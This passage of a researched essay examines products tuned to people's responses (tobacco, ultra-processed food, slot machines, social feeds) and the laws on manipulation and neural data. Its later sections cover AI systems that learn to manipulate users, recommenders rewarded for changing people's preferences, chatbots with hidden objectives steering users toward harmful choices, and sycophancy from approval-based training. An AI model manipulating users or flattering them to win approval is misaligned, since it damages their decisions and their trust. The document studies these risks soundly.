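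Elias, Hendlin and Ling (2018), in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, found that an internal Philip Morris group of pharmacologists and psychologists, convened in 2000, treated nicotine's effect on the brain as one cause of smoking among several, along with stress, friends and the sensory experience. One of the group's aims was to help change the product.

The EEG studies also exposed a case of proxy gaming. American regulators rated cigarettes with a machine that took standard puffs. Barclay, a brand sold as very low in tar, had air channels in its filter that stayed open in the machine but that smokers' lips tended to close. Philip Morris found that Barclay, a rival's brand, affected smokers' brains far more than expected from its machine rating, and about as much as the stronger Merit. Even without such a filter, smokers could get a stronger effect than a cigarette's rating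 implied. When ten people were free to smoke a cigarette rated at 0.11 milligrams of nicotine however they liked, their brain responses were comparable to those from much stronger brands.

### Sweetness, salt and texture

Food companies have mostly tuned their products with ratings. A company makes many versions of a drink that differ in sweetness, has people taste and score them, and fits a curve such as:

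liking = a + b × sweetness − c × sweetness²

Liking rises with sweetness, peaks at b ÷ 2c and then falls, because people find very sweet drinks cloying. Howard Moskowitz, a psychologist who consulted for the industry, called the peak the bliss point. The journalist Michael Moss describes in *Salt Sugar Fat* (2013) how Moskowitz's team developed a new flavor of Dr Pepper by testing 61 formulas in 3,904 tastings. Companies do similar work on salt and texture, including the pressure at which a potato chip snaps.

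Because liking peaks at a certain level of sugar, optimizing for it limits the sugar in each mouthful but not the number of mouthfuls people take. Ratings can also mislead the company. Before launching New Coke in 1985, Coca-Cola ran taste tests with about 200,000 people, who preferred it to the original. Customers were so angry at losing the old drink that the company brought it back within three months. A blind sip test doesn't measure attachment to a brand or whether someone wants a whole can.

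The best-known experiment on how such foods affect people compared ultra-processed food with unprocessed food. Ultra-processed foods are industrial formulations made largely from extracted ingredients and additives. For *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) housed 20 adults in a hospital research unit for four weeks. The participants spent two weeks on each diet, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The researchers matched the two sets of meals for calories offered, sugar, fat, fiber and salt.

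People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on it and lost the same amount on the other diet. Yet their ratings of how pleasant the meals were differed by only 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. With 20 people, the data are compatible with a real difference of about 11 points, so the results don't establish that the diets were equally enjoyable. But they do make it unlikely that extra pleasure explains most of the extra eating.

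Several other features of the meals could explain the difference in calories eaten. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 calories a minute. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed meals and snacks had almost twice as many calories per gram. They also had slightly less protein, and Hall and colleagues calculated that eating more to make up for this could account for at most half of the difference. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of the trial, found that people on the unprocessed diet ate meals that were 57 percent heavier but had fewer calories, because they chose a lot of fruit and vegetables.

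A later Dutch trial isolated one of these features much better. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two diets, both almost entirely ultra-processed and equally well liked. One consisted of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly, and the other of foods they eat fast. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and the gap did not shrink over two weeks. The slow diet also had less fat and more protein, but the researchers found that this did not account for the result.

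Texture can change how much people eat by hundreds of calories a day without changing how much they like the food. A company that tuned its recipes only for liking therefore wouldn't know whether it was making people eat more or less. If it tuned for the amount people buy, it would tend to end up with soft foods that are quick to eat, even if nobody there intended to make customers overeat.

Taste and health diverged more visibly in a longer British trial. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, gave 55 overweight adults free food delivered to them for eight weeks on each diet. Participants lost 2.1 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.1 percent on the ultra-processed diet. They rated the flavors of the ultra-processed diet higher but reported better control of their cravings on the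 minimally processed one. Ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one.

Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, argues that commentators have read too much into these results. Louie points out that someone who loses 1 percent of their weight on ultra-processed food has not overeaten, and that a diet won't help people who abandon it. Louie's main objection is that the trials compared different foods, so they can't show that processing is to blame. In a Japanese trial, nine men ate 814 more calories a day on ultra-processed food, but that diet also had much less fiber. According to *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, a Danish trial with 43 men found no significant difference in calories between the diets.

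These trials show that some foods now on sale lead people to eat more than they otherwise would, at least for a few weeks. None of them tested optimization itself, which would require comparing a recipe before and after a company tuned it. A trial at the National Institutes of Health comes closer to testing the individual properties a company would tune. BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists 66 participants and four diets, three of them ultra-processed. The diets vary calorie density and "hyperpalatable" foods separately.

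### Slot machines

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years in Las Vegas interviewing gamblers and the people who design and manage gambling machines. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she describes an industry that judges a machine largely by "time on device", meaning how long players stay at it. Casinos can measure this precisely, because machines log every bet and loyalty cards link the bets to individual players.

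Time is valuable because the odds do the rest:

expected loss per hour = bet × spins per hour × house edge

A slot machine player who bets $1 a spin, 600 times an hour, against a house edge of 8 percent loses an average of $48 an hour. Machines that take money too quickly drive players away, so designers learned to return much of it in frequent small wins. They also replaced levers with buttons and coins with credits, which made each bet faster and removed reasons to pause.

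Time on device is an excellent proxy for revenue but a poor one for enjoyment. Many of the heavy gamblers Schüll interviewed said they no longer played to win. They wanted to stay in an absorbed state they called "the zone", and some found a big win irritating because it interrupted them. Her interviews explain how the machines keep people who already have gambling problems playing, but they can't show how common such problems are or which features cause them.

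Experiments have since isolated some of these features. On a modern slot machine, a player can bet 5 cents on each of 20 lines and win 30 cents on one of them. The machine flashes its lights and plays music, although the player has lost 70 cents. Psychologists call this a loss disguised as a win. In 2010, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues found that 40 novice players sweated as much after these losses as after real wins. But in a larger experiment with 157 people in 2015, Dixon and colleagues found that the sweat response was no bigger than for ordinary losses.

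In the 2015 experiment, most people who heard the usual sounds mistook disguised losses for wins and overestimated how often they had won. When the researchers instead played a negative sound after every loss, the mistake disappeared. The researchers assigned people to the sounds at random, so this is good evidence that the sounds caused the misjudgment, but not that they lead people into gambling problems.

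Near misses, where the reels stop just short of a jackpot, are a more disputed case. Clark and colleagues reported in 2009 that people found near misses less pleasant than other losses but wanted to play more after them, provided they had chosen the symbol themselves. This is an example of wanting separating from liking. Near misses also activated parts of the striatum that responded to wins. But Pisklak and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020, ran new experiments, and found little support for the idea that near misses keep people playing.

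In the most useful experiment, published in 2005, Sharpe and colleagues altered real gambling machines in Australian clubs and hotels. Capping bets at $1 led people to play for less time and lose less. Slowing the reels and limiting which banknotes the machines accepted had no clear benefit. The features that raise time on device may therefore not all be equally responsible for the harm.

### How a feed ranks posts

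A social media platform usually has far more posts available than a user will read, so it scores each one and shows the highest first. The score is a weighted sum of predictions about what that user will do:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(long view) + …

Each P is a probability estimated by a model trained on past behavior, and each w is a weight the company chooses. Twitter's 2023 ranking used ten such predictions, including whether a user would reply or stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. The weights Twitter published included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −74 for negative feedback, such as asking to see less of something.

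Suppose a photograph of a garden has a 10 percent chance of getting a like from a certain user and a 0.2 percent chance of getting a reply. It scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.002, or 0.077. An insulting political post with a 3 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply scores 0.285, so it ranks far above the garden despite being less than a third as likely to get a like. If the political post also has a 0.3 percent chance of negative feedback, it loses 0.222 and drops to 0.063, below the garden. The ranking depends heavily on the weights, and on how many annoyed users give negative feedback instead of replying angrily.

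Platforms optimize feeds much more strongly than food companies can optimize food. They score posts separately for each user and train on what the user does next. People who post can see what succeeds and may produce more of it.

In 2018, Facebook tried to improve its proxy and created a new problem. That January, it announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. According to internal documents reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, the new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a simple reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, adjusted for how close the people were.

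Facebook's own researchers warned that the formula was rewarding outrage. It counted conversation, which seems a better sign of value than time spent watching a video but also includes arguments. Some European political parties told the company that they had shifted toward negative posts because those now spread further. This evidence is suggestive, but there was no controlled comparison, and parties have their own reasons for blaming an algorithm. Facebook came closer to a test in 2020, when it reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. The *Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active.

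### What users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) audited Twitter by comparing its ranking with users' own judgments. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

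The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about that side. Readers said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred the chronological political tweets by 0.18.

Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So engagement, the proxy, clearly rose, while users' stated satisfaction barely changed overall and fell for political tweets. On this evidence, engagement seems to work tolerably as a signal for most tweets but badly for a kind of content that provokes people into responding.

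The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one moment, so it doesn't show whether the feed changed anyone's views. Longer experiments have had mixed results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people onto the algorithm increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects. Both results could be right, because people who follow new accounts while using an algorithm keep seeing those accounts after it is switched off.

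William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network that allows this, and randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to them around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it, compared with a chronological feed. Users came to see their network as more hostile, but they did not post, like or share significantly more. A feed can therefore show much more of the content a proxy favors without producing much more of the behavior the proxy predicts.

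### Ranking by surveys and other signals

Platforms can also survey users. A company asks a small share of them a question such as "Was this post worth your time?", trains a model to predict the answers, and adds the predicted answer to the ranking score. YouTube first ranked videos by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it switched to viewing time, and it later added predictions of how users would rate a video in a survey.

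Most users never answer a survey, so the model has much less data on satisfaction than on clicks and may learn little beyond what clicks already show. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a feed from people's actual answers, using the ten tweets each user rated highest out of about 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

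A stated preference is therefore also a flawed proxy. People may want to hear only from those who agree with them, even after thinking about it. The simulation had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with thousands might find civil opponents whom users would welcome. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, they reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

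The Bluesky experiment also tested a third feed that didn't involve asking users any questions. It lowered the ranking of people who post constantly and of posts likely to be toxic, and raised posts likely to start a constructive exchange. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Such corrections can overshoot. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that a "bridging" algorithm in simulated feeds reduced moralized and emotional political posts but led people to underestimate how common some of these posts were.

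In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer about a working group that included representatives of seven platforms. The group's paper concluded that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, and that adding survey answers and measures of quality can keep them coming back even more. If that is generally true, a company that optimizes for short-term engagement is hurting itself as well as its users.

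ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts. People then spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Facebook found something similar in 2020, when it trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" in a survey. According to the *New York Times*, showing fewer of these posts made people open Facebook less often, and the company adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits. The survey gave Facebook a better proxy for what users valued, but the company still used visits to decide how much weight to give it.

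### People choose these products

A defender of these companies can reasonably argue that customers are adults who keep coming back, and that researchers shouldn't tell them what they value. Ultra-processed food is cheap and convenient. The ingredients for Hall's ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week for 2,000 calories a day, compared with $151 for the unprocessed meals, not counting the time spent cooking. Most people who play slot machines do not develop a gambling problem. Twitter users could switch to a chronological feed, and Milli's participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall.

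In an experiment published in 2020, Allcott and colleagues found that the typical Facebook user wanted about $100 to leave the site for four weeks. But those who were paid to leave became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, and used Facebook less once they were free to return. Habit was probably part of the reason users wanted so much money to leave.

Choices can also mislead when they depend on what other people do. Bursztyn and colleagues found that American university students would need $59 on average to leave TikTok for a month while others stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, leave together. Someone may use a feed every day because their friends are there and still prefer that none of them were on it.

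The argument that people choose these products because they want them is strongest for food, where people switch brands easily and many are satisfied, and weakest for cigarettes, which most users say they want to give up. For gambling, its strength depends on whose choices count. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers, a small minority of players, supplied about 40 percent of the money spent on gambling machines. A company that maximizes total playing time will learn mostly from its heaviest players, whose behavior is the worst guide to what they want.

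### Which products get studied

These four products are famous because many people think they do harm, so nobody can tell from them how often tuning a product to people's responses turns out badly. An optician who asks a patient which of two lenses is better is also using quick responses to guide a search, and the patient leaves with clearer sight. Engineers have tuned hearing aids, keyboards and car seats in much the same way, though few researchers run trials to find out whether a comfortable chair harms people.

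The comparison suggests that trouble is more likely when the measure is further from what people want, the search is longer, and people's regrets don't lead to corrections. The optician asks about something very close to what the patient wants, the search is short, and a patient who gets headaches can come back for different lenses. A slot machine's designers measure something that the player may regret, test their designs against it over an enormous number of bets, and lose nothing when a player regrets the evening but returns the next day.

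## Manipulation concerns and the rules that answer them

A car commercial can mention a long warranty, which is ordinary persuasion if the warranty exists. It can also hint to lonely viewers that people who own the car have friends, which exploits a weakness. Enough commercials like this may change what viewers want by making them care more about cars.

Some of these buyers are better able to complain than others. One can read the warranty, and another may notice that the car hasn't helped them make friends. But a buyer who has come to care about cars will probably be pleased with the purchase and say so in a survey, so a company that checks its influence by asking customers whether they are satisfied won't find a problem.

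### Four features of manipulation

Philosophers don't agree on where manipulation begins. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the proposed definitions by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They focus mainly on systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it.

Slot machine software that varies its sounds by trial and error to keep people playing might settle on cheerful music for losing spins. It would have an incentive to play the music if doing so raised its reward during training, which would happen if players who mistook losses for wins stayed longer.

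Intent, in this sense, is a stricter condition. A system meets it if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, whether or not it has a mind. A program that only keeps whatever worked may not qualify. One possible test is to change the effect of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. For example, if players wore earplugs and the software switched from sounds to flashing lights, intent would be more plausible.

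Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The players hear the music, but most don't know that it makes them miscount their wins. Harm is measured against what would have happened otherwise, in this case an evening on the same machine with sounds that don't mislead them.

None of the four settles the matter alone. Many systems have incentives that never affect their behavior. Some covert influence, such as making organ donation the default on a form, is arguably good for people. Measuring harm requires a baseline, but people's tastes and opinions change even without a machine's influence.

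Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but don't accept it. But it is unclear how much people have to know. Viewers know that a commercial is meant to sell something, but almost none of them know that a firm picked this cut because it made volunteers sweat. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that can still backfire. For example, a casino could post a notice explaining the music, and players might still misjudge their losses.

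### When a system can change its judge

Most methods for training AI to satisfy people assume that each person's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the AI can change those preferences. Its main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them.

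Suppose Bob uses a video service on two evenings. An evening without conspiracy videos scores 0. Bob now would score an evening with them at −100, but watching them would make him a believer by the next evening, when he would score the same videos at +100. An evening without them would return him to his original views. The service adds up the scores for the two evenings, so someone has to decide which version of Bob assigns the scores.

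| Evenings with conspiracy videos | Scored by Bob as he was at the start | Scored by Bob as he is each evening | Scored by Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Second only | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| Both | −200 | 0 | +200 |

A service that satisfies Bob's original preferences never shows him the videos, and one that satisfies his final preferences shows them on both evenings. Scoring each evening by the preferences Bob has at the time produces a tie, which a third evening breaks in favor of the videos, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 0. A stronger initial objection only delays this, so if Bob started at −300, the total would be positive after five evenings. "Satisfy Bob's preferences" can therefore mean three different things, two of which can reward the service for converting him.

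Recommenders trained on clicks resemble the third column, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. A pulse sensor or an EEG cap would have the same problem. Chatbots trained on ratings people give after reading an answer are closer to the last column.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing. If the changed person can give higher scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever would, a system that maximizes moment-by-moment scores over a long enough period will always cause the change. Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, a service optimized only for the next click will use misleading headlines, because the later loss of trust isn't counted.

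Sticking with the original preferences isn't safe either. If Bob had been a believer when the service first learned his tastes, it would keep him one even if he later had doubts. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that kept pursuing his original ambition would make him miserable.

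The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds faults in all of them. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to no action. For Bob, that rules out everything except leaving him alone. It would also rule out some influence that most of us welcome. The table would stay the same if we replaced the conspiracy videos with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, so we can't use the mathematics to decide which version of a person to trust.

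### The "buy button"

Early critics of neuromarketing worried that advertisers could activate a "buy button", a spot in the brain that makes people buy. This would work only if activity in that spot reliably led to a purchase and advertisers could trigger it through a screen.

The nearest candidate for a "buy button" in the brain is the nucleus accumbens. In a 2007 experiment, Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned 26 people as they decided whether to buy products, and used activity in this and two other regions to predict each decision. The predictions were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In 2008, Knutson and colleagues found that showing 15 men erotic pictures made them more likely to switch to a risky gamble, and that activity in the nucleus accumbens partly accounted for the shift. So an irrelevant picture can probably influence a choice through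 this region. But the pictures changed only some choices in a small laboratory study, which is far less control than a buy button would give.

Emily Murphy, Judy Illes and Peter Reiner framed the later ethical debate in *Neuroethics of Neuromarketing* (2008). They distinguished two risks. The research or marketing might harm people by exploiting them, and it might threaten consumers' autonomy, though only if the methods became effective enough. They called influence so effective that consumers couldn't detect it "stealth neuromarketing". Their proposed code of ethics included protection for vulnerable groups and honest claims about what the methods can do.

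Steven Stanton, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Scott Huettel replied in 2017 that the usual worries about autonomy, privacy and control were not serious ethical problems, given what neuromarketing could do at the time. They were more concerned that companies kept their methods secret. Some vendors' scores have performed so badly that neuromarketing may mislead its clients more often than anyone else.

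Consent is a harder problem than this exchange suggests. The volunteers in a test agree to it, get paid and can leave, but a code that protects research participants does very little for the millions of people who later see the winning commercial without having agreed to anything.

### Popcorn and Coca-Cola

Fear of hidden influence in advertising is older than brain scanning. In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed messages during films at a New Jersey cinema, too briefly for anyone to notice, telling people to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18 percent, but he never published the data. In 1962 he admitted to *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to mean anything, and in 1992 Stuart Rogers argued that Vicary had never run the experiment.

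A Canadian broadcaster tried the technique in 1958, flashing "telephone now" hundreds of times during a program. Calls did not increase. When the station asked viewers to guess the message, many wrote that they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about Vicary.

Careful experiments have since found small effects under narrow conditions. In 2006, Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea brand at students, who then became more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. Such effects can also be brief. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1996 that a hidden word affected how people classified a later word only if the later word followed within about a tenth of a second.

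Greenwald's group had also tested self-help tapes with hidden messages in 1991, secretly swapping the labels on half of them. The tapes improved neither memory nor self-esteem, but many users believed they had improved in the one named on the label.

Hidden messages are therefore a poor model for what neuromarketers do. Vicary claimed to hide the stimulus itself, whereas viewers can see a commercial chosen by brain response but can't see how it was chosen.

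### Can weak predictors manipulate anyone?

In the pooled brain-scan studies, brain activity accounts for little more than 1 percent of the variation in messages' success. A skeptic can reasonably doubt that anyone could control people with such a weak signal.

Studies of advertising itself give the skeptic more support. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on political advertisements with about 34,000 Americans and reported in 2020 that the advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect varied little between advertisements or kinds of viewer, so personalizing them would gain little. Susanne Schmidt and Martin Eisend pooled experiments on repeated advertising in 2015 and found that attitudes toward a brand stopped improving after about ten exposures.

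But the argument is flawed because predicting a response is different from causing one. In the experiments, the music on losing spins misled most novice players, and nobody had to predict which players it would work on. People may respond strongly to a trick the search happens to find, even if the predictor is weak.

Small effects can also add up across a population. In 2010 Facebook showed about 61 million American users a message encouraging them to vote, usually with pictures of friends who had voted. The researchers estimated that this produced about 340,000 extra votes, or one for every 180 people shown the message. The message was open and arguably good for democracy, and it barely affected the average person. But an influence of that size could swing a close election, so a population can be harmed even if nobody in it has lost control of their choices.

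Personalization and feedback can increase the effect on individuals. Suppose a company has two messages. Each makes one type of person 2 percentage points more likely to buy and the other type 2 points less likely. With equal numbers of each type, sending everyone the same message achieves nothing on average. If software guesses each person's type correctly 60 percent of the time, the average gain is:

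0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points

Now suppose the software records 25 reactions from each person, each an independent clue that is right 60 percent of the time. The majority will be right about 85 percent of the time, which raises the gain to about 1.4 points. Real clues from one person overlap, so accuracy would improve more slowly, but a weak predictor can still get stronger as the software records more reactions.

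The field evidence on personalization is mixed. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that, in campaigns that reached 3.5 million people, advertisements matched to personality got up to 40 percent more clicks and 50 percent more purchases than mismatched ones. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software had chosen which users saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

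Conversation may be a stronger tool for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives, but no instructions on which tactics to use, steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions.

The skeptic is mostly right about neuromarketing as companies have practiced it. A firm tests a few dozen volunteers, then shows everyone the same commercial and never learns how a particular viewer reacted. The skeptic's argument is much weaker for a feed or a chatbot, which can adjust to each person's reactions every day using clicks alone.

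### What the law can reach

Laws can restrict what companies measure or what they do with the measurements. In the test of ten cuts, a rule about collecting data protects the volunteers but not the audience, who need a rule about design or influence.

| Rule | What it restricts | Does it reach optimization? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation | AI techniques that distort decisions and cause significant harm | Yes, in severe cases | In force |
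| EU AI Act, emotions at work and in education | Inferring emotions from biometric data | No | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risky design on very large platforms | Yes | Preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta |
| US state neural-data laws | Collecting and using neural data | Barely | Five states |
| California AB 1883 | AI tools that monitor workers' emotions or nerves | No | Signed in September |
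| French Civil Code | Brain imaging for commercial purposes | Only by preventing the scan | In force |
| UNESCO recommendation | Manipulative uses of neural data, among others | Yes | Not binding |

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

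The manipulation ban covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behavior, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone planned the harm. The word "purposefully" in the ban makes this less clear when a system learned a manipulative technique by trial and error. The European Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines that a system can learn such techniques without its provider intending it.

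The threshold of significant harm is the greater obstacle. Picking the wrong shampoo because of a well-chosen commercial won't meet it, and the Act's preamble says that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative. The preamble's discussion of vulnerable people does include harms that accumulate over time, which would matter in a case about a gambling app. No such case has tested the wording. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that authorities had announced no formal enforcement of any of the bans by April 2026, although they had applied since February 2025.

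The Act also bars employers, schools and universities from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Marketing laboratories may still use it this way. Emotion recognition in other settings counts as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. An amending regulation, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* dates to July 2026, postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

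### Proceedings over addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to covering ordinary optimization. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to mental well-being, even without proof that a platform deceived a user.

In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Act. It argued that endlessly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the fine could reach 6 percent of the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance earned the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

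The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram in July. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told Meta to disable both features or face fines of up to $12 billion.

In November, the EU issued a second finding against TikTok, over "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows vulnerable users more and more content that can damage their mental health. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the EU told TikTok to change its personalized For You feed. All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them.

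The November case could matter most for optimization. If Meta disables autoplay but keeps training its feed to maximize engagement, the training may produce a feed that holds people's attention in some other way. Requiring Meta to change how the feed ranks videos would change what the system optimizes for. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) draws on research by Amnesty International and argues that lasting reform needs binding design rules rather than quick fixes.

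In the United States, families, school districts and states have sued social media companies, alleging that their products' addictive design injured children. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict companies from showing minors personalized "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. The laws apply to the ranking itself, whatever data it uses. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law in court.

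### Neural data and brain scans

American laws on neural data have a narrower purpose. *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (Pluribus News, 2026) lists five as of July: Colorado's and California's from 2024, Connecticut's and Montana's from 2025, and Vermont's from 2026. Delaware's legislature had passed a sixth, but the governor had not yet signed it.

California's law is among the broader ones. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) explains that it covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, and lets consumers limit a company's use of them to what is reasonably necessary for the product they asked for. The law excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, so a record of which videos someone replayed clearly doesn't count. It is arguable whether a skin sensor's readings count, because the sensor measures sweat, which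 peripheral nerves control.

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) objects that many of the state definitions cover only the central nervous system, and that companies can learn a lot about mental activity from other data. The medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such laws, told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data, not to regulate algorithms that might use it.

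Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) is worded more broadly, recognizing a right to protection from unauthorized "manipulation of an individual's brain activity". But it sets no penalty and defines none of its terms, leaving an advisory council to propose definitions by January 2027. An earlier version, Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), defined "consciousness bypass" as using neurotechnology to manipulate brain activity with electrical or optical stimuli without the person's awareness. Even that definition would probably not have covered a commercial tuned on other people's brain scans.

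California added a workplace rule, Assembly Bill 1883, on 30 September 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotional states or collect neural data, with some exemptions, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, including in the use of neural data. But Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the commission has to judge unfairness and deception case by case.

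UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025 that addresses far more of the problem. According to a guide from UNESCO's national commissions, it covers eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance when companies use them to infer mental states. It also names recommender systems, neuromarketing and "closed-loop environments", which respond to a user's signals as they arrive. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that the recommendation urges governments to ban the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems and any use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep.

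France has had the bluntest rule since 2011. Its Civil Code permits brain imaging only for medicine, scientific research and some court cases, so a company may not scan people there to test commercials. The rule doesn't cover measurements of gaze, sweat or clicks, and it doesn't stop a company from showing French viewers a commercial that it tested on volunteers abroad. It also doesn't clearly cover an advertiser that uses an encoding model, because using one requires no new scans.

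## AI models trained on expressed approval

Laws on brain data don't cover the ratings and clicks that chatbot developers mostly use. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into opening a café. She reads an encouraging answer, feels better and presses thumbs-up. She won't know for a year or two whether the advice was good, but the developer can use her rating in training straight away. That will make the chatbot a little more likely to encourage other people who ask about their plans.

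### From a click to a reward

Developers collect approval in several forms. They can ask people to score answers and train a reward model to predict the scores. Often they have paid raters choose between two answers instead, because people compare more consistently than they score. The usual assumption is then:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so a developer can train the reward model to predict how likely an answer is to get one. Or the developer can skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly toward answers that people approved of and away from those they didn't.

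Raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed a set of raters' comparisons in 2023 and found that, other things being equal, matching the user's beliefs made an answer up to about 6 percentage points more likely to be preferred. If raters choose the agreeing answer 56 percent of the time, the formula gives it an extra reward of 0.24.

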